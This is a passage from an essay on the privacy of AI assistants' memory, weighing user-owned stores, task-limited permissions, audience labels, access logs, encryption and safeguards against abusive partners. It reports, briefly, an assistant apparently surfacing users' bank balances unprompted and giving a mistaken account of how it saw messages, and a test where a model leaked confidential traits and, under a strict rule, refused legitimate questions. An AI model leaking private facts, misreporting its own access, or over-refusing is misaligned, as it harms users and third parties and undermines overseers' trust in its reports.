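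The argument makes it awkward for Otto's friends to ask him to erase a note about them. If his notes are part of his memory, erasing one is a little like giving him amnesia. But the argument would protect only notes he had made or accepted, not a page an agent wrote about a friend without his knowledge.

A man who can't get home without his notes has a strong claim to keep them and to stop others from tampering with them, whether or not the notes count as part of his mind.

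### A memory that the user owns

Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) calls for "portable, persistent personal memory", a store that users govern and can take from one assistant to another. The proposal is meant to give users the benefits of a long memory without leaving it in a provider's control. The report came out of a March 2026 workshop at Stanford, which the university organised with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

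The report makes perhaps the best case for persistent memory. Patients have to repeat their allergies and past treatments to each new clinic, often when they are ill, and children who change schools or learning apps have to show again what they know. In one example, a girl called Alice switches to a new maths app and lets it see only her maths progress and learning preferences. The new app can start at the right level on the first day, and neither app owns her record.

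The proposed system would record facts with the user's permission and note where each came from. It would then merge duplicates and resolve contradictions, keeping the user's own statements separate from a model's inferences. When an app requested information, one component would check what the user had authorised and another would select the minimum needed for the task. The system would log every access, and the user could withdraw permission at any time.

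This proposal accepts the first premise of the argument for total access but rejects its conclusion, since no outside app would ever get unlimited access. It would also weaken the provider's competitive advantage, because a user could leave without losing her history.

The proposal still has problems. The component that selects the minimum would have to judge which facts belong in which setting, and the models in CIMemories were bad at this. Withdrawing permission wouldn't delete what an app had already copied. A single store would also give a controlling partner who had the password easy access to everything in it. Errors would be shared along with accurate data. The report's sample vaccination record, last updated in February 2026, lists a flu shot dated October 2026, presumably a typo. In a working system, every clinic the family used might receive that error.

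Earlier personal data stores failed partly because people didn't want to manage them. Stanford HAI hopes that instructions in ordinary language, such as "share my maths grades but not English", will make this easier. The report also proposes legal protection for conversations with AI, similar to that for conversations between a client and a lawyer. This would have helped Bradley Heppner keep his defence notes private, though lawmakers would need exceptions for cases such as Darren Zhou's threats.

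### Safeguards can contain the remaining risks

Most of the safeguards that look promising would make access less than total. An expiry date limits what an assistant keeps, separate computers limit what it can combine, and an approval screen limits what it can do alone. A defender who relies on them is arguing for something more modest than total access. Encryption is the main exception, because it can prevent the provider from reading the data while the assistant still uses all of it, though it doesn't protect the user from a partner who knows the phone's passcode.

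### What the argument does support

Relevant knowledge does make assistants more helpful, and people are free to share much of what concerns only themselves. Consent can justify even open-ended uses if they have a clear purpose and the user can change her mind. A provider with an enforceable duty of loyalty would deserve more trust than one without.

Together, these points support broad access on request. A user may let her assistant search widely in her own accounts when a task requires it, and let it keep the facts she needs for purposes she has chosen, as long as the provider can't use those facts for its own benefit. For the blind man with the insurance forms, that could mean access to nearly every account he has. He would lose little if the assistant forgot afterward what his claims were for.

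Some people will understand all this and still want an assistant that remembers everything. Adults are entitled to take serious risks with their own privacy, and for someone who lives alone and keeps few secrets, the choice may be sensible. But her choice can't release the provider from its duties to her or to the people who write to her, and it is no reason to make total access the default for anyone else.

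## Who may open the record, and on what terms

If an assistant may search widely whenever a task requires it, somebody has to decide what the task requires. An access rule can settle this in advance. A complete rule specifies who may read the record, which part of it, for which task, and who is told about the access.

When Matt Robb chose "always allow" for his Marketplace profile, he specified who could read his record and which part, but Muse could use that part for any task without telling him. A fuller rule would have let Muse read his pickup address only to send it to a buyer he had accepted, and would have required Muse to show him the message before sending it.

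Besides the assistant, the user, anyone holding the user's phone, people who get messages from the assistant, the provider's staff and a court may all see parts of the record. Software can enforce a rule only against readers it can distinguish, and it can't distinguish a user from a partner who has typed her password. The companies that hold the original data can also refuse to give agents access. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase won't let agents operate customers' accounts and that Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site.

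### Permission for one task

An agent with standing permission can use a source at any time, while an agent with permission for one task must ask for what it needs and loses access when the task ends. Meta told Axios that users can limit Muse's permissions to a particular task, service, transaction or period, so Robb could presumably have limited it to a single sale.

A short-lived permission also keeps the record smaller, as long as the service deletes its copies when the permission ends. Otherwise the assistant loses access to the mailbox but keeps the emails it has already copied, as Claire Vo says Instinct did.

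Asking for approval interrupts the user, and asking too often can defeat the purpose. Meta's executives told Axios they knew that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Suppose an agent asks 30 times a day, or about 11,000 times a year, and the user would refuse 11 of those requests if she read them. If she reads a fifth of the requests, about nine of the bad ones get through. Now suppose the agent asks only about the riskiest tenth of its actions, which include eight of the 11 bad ones, and she reads 90% of the requests. She catches about seven, and about four get through, including the three the agent never asked about. These numbers are invented, but they show how asking less often can protect her more if the company picks the right actions to ask about.

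A permission may also cover more than the user expects. Ma, citing Reuters, describes a Meta employee who got messages from Muse about apps he hadn't connected, then discovered that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Meta replied that Android users must opt in to notification access, and that employees test versions the public doesn't have. Even so, someone who opts in lets Muse read some content from every app that sends notifications, including encrypted messages and perhaps bank login codes. A permission limited to named apps would be safer.

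### Separate stores

An assistant could keep health, work, money and family in separate stores and open only the one a task needs. That would have kept Shane Mac's bank balances out of Slack, no matter how poor the model's judgement was.

Muse's dedicated computer keeps other people's agents out, according to Meta, but it doesn't separate one user's bank data from the family calendar.

Many useful tasks need facts from more than one area. Meta gives the example of an agent that recalls friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. If a friend avoids gluten because of coeliac disease, planning the party requires a fact about her health. The user would have to copy that fact into the store used for social plans or let the agent open both stores, and every exception weakens the separation between them.

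A single store can also mix what people said openly with what they said in confidence. A "work" store might hold both what a colleague told the whole team and what he told the user in private over a drink.

### Checking who is in the conversation

In August 2026, an independent researcher proposed labelling each memory with the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, describes an agent that takes part in conversations on its owner's behalf. Before the agent replies, ordinary code compares each memory's label with the people in the current conversation. Let V be the set of people who can see the reply, and Aud(m) the set of people who were present for memory m. The memory may enter the context window only if:

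V ⊆ Aud(m)

In words, everyone in the conversation must also have been there when the agent recorded the fact.

Suppose a user told the agent privately about their depression. A friend, Ana, told the user in a one-to-one chat that she had started drinking again. Ana, Ben and the user then planned a party in a group chat.

| Memory | User alone | User and Ana | User, Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
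| The user's depression | Available | Withheld | Withheld |
| Ana's relapse | Available | Available | Withheld |
| The party | Available | Available | Available |

If the software can't establish who is in a conversation, it treats the conversation as public and releases only public facts. The rule also limits the damage from planted memories. If Ben plants a false claim in the group chat, the agent can't bring it into a conversation with outsiders, though the claim may still mislead the user.

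Liu argues that filtering the finished message comes too late, because the model has already read the forbidden fact. A filter that worked might satisfy a user who cares only about what the landlord reads, but a filter could easily miss hints like the requests for blackout curtains in Huang and colleagues' tests. Keeping the insomnia out of what the model reads would remove the reason for such a request.

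Liu tested the rule on 79 invented scenarios, which included prying questions, unclear lists of participants and planted memories. No forbidden fact entered the context window, and the software fell back to public facts in all 16 cases where it should have. These tests check whether the code follows the rule, but they are little evidence of how the system would fare against real attackers. A membership test can let a forbidden fact through only if the code or a label is wrong, and Liu acknowledges that the result holds by construction. The comparison system's leaks were also by construction, because Liu defined it to include all the forbidden facts. Liu makes no claims about the quality of the agent's answers.

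The rule would probably also miss the message about late rent. The user typed "Ask my landlord" in a chat with nobody else present, so the model would have had access to the diagnosis. Liu's proposal doesn't cover whether what the agent does next is safe. A service could fix this by counting the landlord as present whenever the agent writes to him. But it would then also have to withhold the diagnosis from the doctor, unless the doctor had been in a conversation where it came up or the user included it in the request.

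The rule sometimes withholds more than necessary. If Ana and Ben have separately told the user about the same wedding, the agent still can't mention it in a chat with both of them. Liu accepts this because an agent that guessed who already knew something would sometimes be wrong. Profiles are harder to handle because one line may draw on ten conversations with different people. Liu's system shows such summaries only to the owner.

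The owner, on the other hand, can see everything, and so can anyone who logs in as the owner.

### What a strict instruction costs

A provider could instead give the model everything and tell it what not to disclose. Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, tested this in October with an agent that served two people in a shared virtual room. They used 40 pairs of fictional people. Each person had a profile of eight traits and revealed four of them in the conversation. One person then asked the agent about the other, for example what Robin liked to do in her free time.

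When Qwen3.6, a mid-sized model, was given only the asker's profile, 3.3% of its answers contained a trait that the other person had not revealed. When it was given both profiles, 45.3% did. For a Mistral model, the share rose from 1.4% to 25.9%. The models hardly ever confused the two people, so attaching each fact to the right person doesn't keep it private.

The researchers then gave Qwen3.6 one of two instructions. The milder one told it to use only what a person had said aloud. The strict one said that each profile was confidential to its owner and that the agent should say it didn't know if asked about anything unsaid.

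| Instruction | Disclosed an unrevealed trait when asked about one | Answered a question about a trait already revealed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Milder | 24.4% | 61.5% |
| Strict | 8.8% | 20.5% |

With the strict instruction, the model still disclosed an unrevealed trait about one time in eleven. It also refused 22 questions that it had previously answered using facts both people had heard. The profiles probably listed those facts too, so the instruction may have made them seem confidential. The last column covers only about 40 questions, too few to tell whether the drop under the milder instruction was due to more than chance.

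Many of the traits were as harmless as watching television, and larger models may follow such instructions better. But the experiment shows why knowing who has already heard what works better than a blunt confidentiality rule. Al-Ratrout and colleagues suggest giving the agent an explicit record of what each person has said aloud, and Liu's labels would provide much the same information.

### A fresh login to browse memories

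A service could ask for a password, PIN or fingerprint again before it shows stored memories or old chats. This would have stopped Lindsey Hall from reading her boyfriend's conversations when she borrowed his laptop to finish an email. It would take most users only a few seconds, because they rarely look at their stored memories.

The login would have to cover questions to the assistant as well as the memory page. Otherwise a partner who couldn't open the page could type, "What have I told you about my marriage?" But few people would keep memory on if every answer that used it required a login. A service could require a login for questions about the user's life but not for requests like a recipe that avoids her allergies, though a model would have to tell these apart and would sometimes get it wrong.

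Repeated identity checks also offer less protection against people who live with the user. Levy and Schneier point out that a partner can often read login codes on the user's locked phone. They cite a woman who unlocked her husband's phone with his finger while he slept, and children whose faces unlocked their parents' iPhones. A PIN used only to open the record would be better, but a partner could demand it.

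### A log, and the messages Muse may have read

A log can record each time the assistant reads a source or a memory, along with the time, the task and the permission it relied on. Levy and Schneier call this an "access trail". It makes secret reading harder, though it doesn't stop anyone from reading. In Norway, for example, salary data is public, but people can see who has looked up theirs.

In September 2026, a dispute arose over whether Muse had permission to read a user's messages. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., was exchanging messages about the new iPhones with Stephen Robles, his podcast co-host. Moments later, Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column. It also flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes Aten as saying, "I never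 gave it permission to read my messages."

Meta denied that Muse could have done this without permission. According to Begeek's *Muse de Meta accusé d’avoir lu des messages privés* (2026), Meta's Andy Stone said a Mac user must turn on both Muse's connection to Messages and Full Disk Access, a setting that lets an app read other apps' files. David Singleton said even a bug wouldn't let Muse get around Apple's protections. Aten maintained that Full Disk Access was off. When he asked Muse to explain, it mentioned syncing notifications from his device, and he suspected it had received the text of the banners on his screen. Singleton replied that Muse's explanation was wrong.

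Manton Reece, a Mac software developer, then ran an independent check. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding test code to an app that, like Muse, runs without some of Apple's usual restrictions. macOS blocked the app when it tried to open the Messages database. Reece also tried to read the database through another program that had Full Disk Access, but macOS displayed a permission request that Aten would have noticed.

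This is good evidence that Muse didn't secretly open the database, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. Meta later said in reply to the employees' complaints that Muse needs accessibility and screen recording permissions to work on a user's behalf on a Mac. An agent with those permissions might see a message on the screen without opening the database, but it isn't clear whether Aten had granted them. Muse could also have guessed. Aten's podcast and columns are public, and the new iPhones were an obvious subject, though the timing would be quite a coincidence.

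Nobody can now establish what Aten's settings were then, whether Muse received the text of his messages, or how it would have done so. Reece also thinks it is very hard to reconstruct what went wrong. Muse already shows users a log of its actions, but settling this dispute would take a log of what it read and under which permission. Separate software would have to write that log, since Muse's own explanation helped so little. Liu's system keeps a similar log. It saves the exact text the model received, links each memory to its source, and records why the software allowed that memory in.

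Meta's own staff ran into a similar problem. Ma reports that one employee was chatting with Muse about tides and fishing when it brought up, unprompted, his balances at two financial companies. Others worried that information had leaked between accounts. A member of Meta's AI team said Muse seemed to be making such things up because of built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. Ma reports that the out-of-context messages were hallucinations. A log would have let the employees check for themselves that Muse hadn't read their bank accounts.

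But a log is one more sensitive record. If it stores the text of everything the assistant reads, deleting a memory will leave a copy in the log. Storing only a pointer to each source would protect the user better but might leave nothing to examine once the source is gone. And if a woman's partner reads her chats on her own phone, the log will show only that her phone was used, though she might notice an entry made while she was in the shower.

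### Encryption that shuts out the provider

Ordinary encryption protects stored files, but a server normally has to decrypt them before a model can use them. Newer processors can shield data from the company operating the machine even while a program is processing that data. Meta plans to use this approach for its encrypted version of Muse.

The user has to know that the server is running the promised software, not a version that secretly saves a copy. WIRED reports that selected security firms will audit the source code. Meta also plans to publish the finished programs and a public log so users can check what they are connecting to. Few users will check, but a researcher who found a mismatch could warn the rest.

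If it works, encrypting the record with a key that only the user holds keeps out curious employees, hackers who break into the provider's storage, and a company that buys the provider out of bankruptcy. A court could still order the provider to hand over the record, but it would receive only unreadable data. It could also seek the key from the user.

The design can fail through mistakes in the software around the processor. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of a related system that lets AI process WhatsApp messages without Meta seeing them. The firm found 28 problems, eight of them severe. That many problems is a reason not to rely on such a system without an audit.

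Encryption also has drawbacks when it works. A user who loses the key may lose years of memories, and a provider that can't read conversations can't report someone like Darren Zhou, who described plans to harm his former girlfriend. Encryption also doesn't protect the emails an agent sends or the original messages in the user's mailbox, and a partner who can unlock the user's phone can read everything the user can.

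### Settings for people who live together

Ordinary security advice tends to overlook that partner, so Levy and Schneier advise designers on how to protect people from those close to them. Much of their advice suits assistants well.

Many phones show the text of messages on a locked screen by default. This is riskier with a personal agent, because it writes without being prompted. A message such as "I found two flats near your sister" might appear while the phone lies on the kitchen table. Notifications could show only that there is a new message, unless the user chooses to show more.

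Automatic deletion should be the default for everyone. If a woman has to turn it on herself, her partner may ask what she is hiding. A default would at least give her an innocent explanation for missing chats. Levy and Schneier warn that suddenly removing a partner's access without such an explanation may be the worst thing a victim can do, a danger they call the "blank slate" problem. They criticise Apple for telling people in a chat when someone stops sharing their location with them. An assistant similarly shouldn't announce that a user has disconnected a shared calendar.

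An intimate attacker, such as a jealous husband, may also be more interested in location, calendars, contacts and messages than in the card number a thief would want. The assistant should therefore protect them with a fresh login at least as carefully as it protects card numbers.

Levy and Schneier warn against treating a household as a single user. Paying for a shared plan shouldn't automatically let someone read everyone's conversations. When they wrote in 2020, Netflix had separate profiles with no privacy between them, while YouTube TV let each person protect a profile with a password. A family plan for an AI assistant should work more like YouTube TV's.

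Access should also change as relationships do. Facebook offered to review people's privacy settings after they recorded a breakup. An assistant could ask every user, every few months, which people and devices should still have access. Levy and Schneier also praise an app for parents of new drivers that showed only which city a teenager was in and stopped working after 100 hours. Parents could similarly receive warnings about serious danger from a teenager's assistant, but no transcripts, and their access could end on a set date.

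### When a login alert puts someone at risk

Many services send an alert when someone logs in from a new device. This is useful for most people because it can reveal a thief within minutes. Levy and Schneier also recommend helping people watch for logins by former partners after a separation. But the same alert can endanger someone who still lives with an abuser.

| Who logs in | If the service alerts every device | If the service only adds a line to a log |
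|---|---|---|
| A thief with a stolen password | The user finds out at once | The user may not notice for months |
| The user's partner, on his own laptop | She finds out, unless he deletes the alert first | She can find out when it is safe to look |
| The user herself, on a friend's phone | Her partner may learn that she is seeking help, and roughly where | He finds out only if he opens the log |

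In all three cases, somebody enters the right password on an unfamiliar device, so a service can't determine from the login alone who needs protection from whom.

The usual response to an alert can cause trouble too. If the user presses "This wasn't me", a service may log the intruder out and ask for a new password. That is the right response to a thief, but if the intruder is an abusive partner, it suddenly cuts off his access and shows him that the user knows about it.

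Because thieves are a risk to everyone, the alert should stay on by default, with some changes. It could show the device and location only after a fresh login. Before people finish logging in, the service could also warn them that it will send an alert and offer a temporary chat that needs no account. A woman using her friend's phone could then stop in time. A thief would learn little from the warning, since most thieves already expect an alert. The user should also be able to mark a login as suspicious without ending it, so she can talk to an advocate before deciding what to do.

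These changes would not help if her partner had set up the account, because the alerts might go to him. They also wouldn't hide her login from him if he could log in again and read the details. She would be safer with a new account that he has never had access to, on a device he can't monitor.

### Which rules work for whom

The table tests the six rules on an ordinary user, a user living with an abuser, a friend who appears in the record without consenting, and a user whose provider has received a court order for the data.

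| Rule | Ordinary user | User living with an abuser | Named third party | User whose provider must hand over data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for one task | Works if requests are few | Leaves less for him to find, but he can approve requests on her phone | The agent reads fewer of her messages | Leaves less to hand over, if the provider deletes its copies |
| Separate stores | Work, with some inconvenience | Help only if he can't open them all | Limit where facts about her can spread | Help little, since the provider holds every store |
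| Check on the recipient | Works for messages to other people | No help, because he logs in as her | Keeps her secrets from outsiders, but not out of the record | No help |
| Fresh login | Stops casual snooping | Stops a quick look, but not a demand for the PIN | Stops people who borrow the user's phone | No help |
| Log of what was read | Can settle disputes | May expose him, or expose her to him | No help unless the user tells her | One more record to hand over |
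| Encryption | Stops the provider and its hackers | No help if he can unlock her phone | Hides the page from the provider, which then can't find it to erase it | Works, unless the court orders the user to unlock it |

All six work for the ordinary user. Only permission limited to a single task helps all four people, and only if the provider deletes its copies when the task ends. Even then, it only partly protects the woman living with an abuser, since he may be able to read the original emails.

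Separate stores and the check on the recipient help the ordinary user and the friend, although a norm against keeping files on non-users would help the friend more. Requiring a fresh login also helps both of them, and it gives the woman living with an abuser a little protection. Encryption is the only one of the six measures that offers much protection against a court order to the provider. A log is the measure most likely to harm someone it should protect, so it should require a fresh login to open and erase old entries after a month or two.

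A provider can combine all six rules because they stop different readers, but none protects a woman whose partner can make her unlock her phone.
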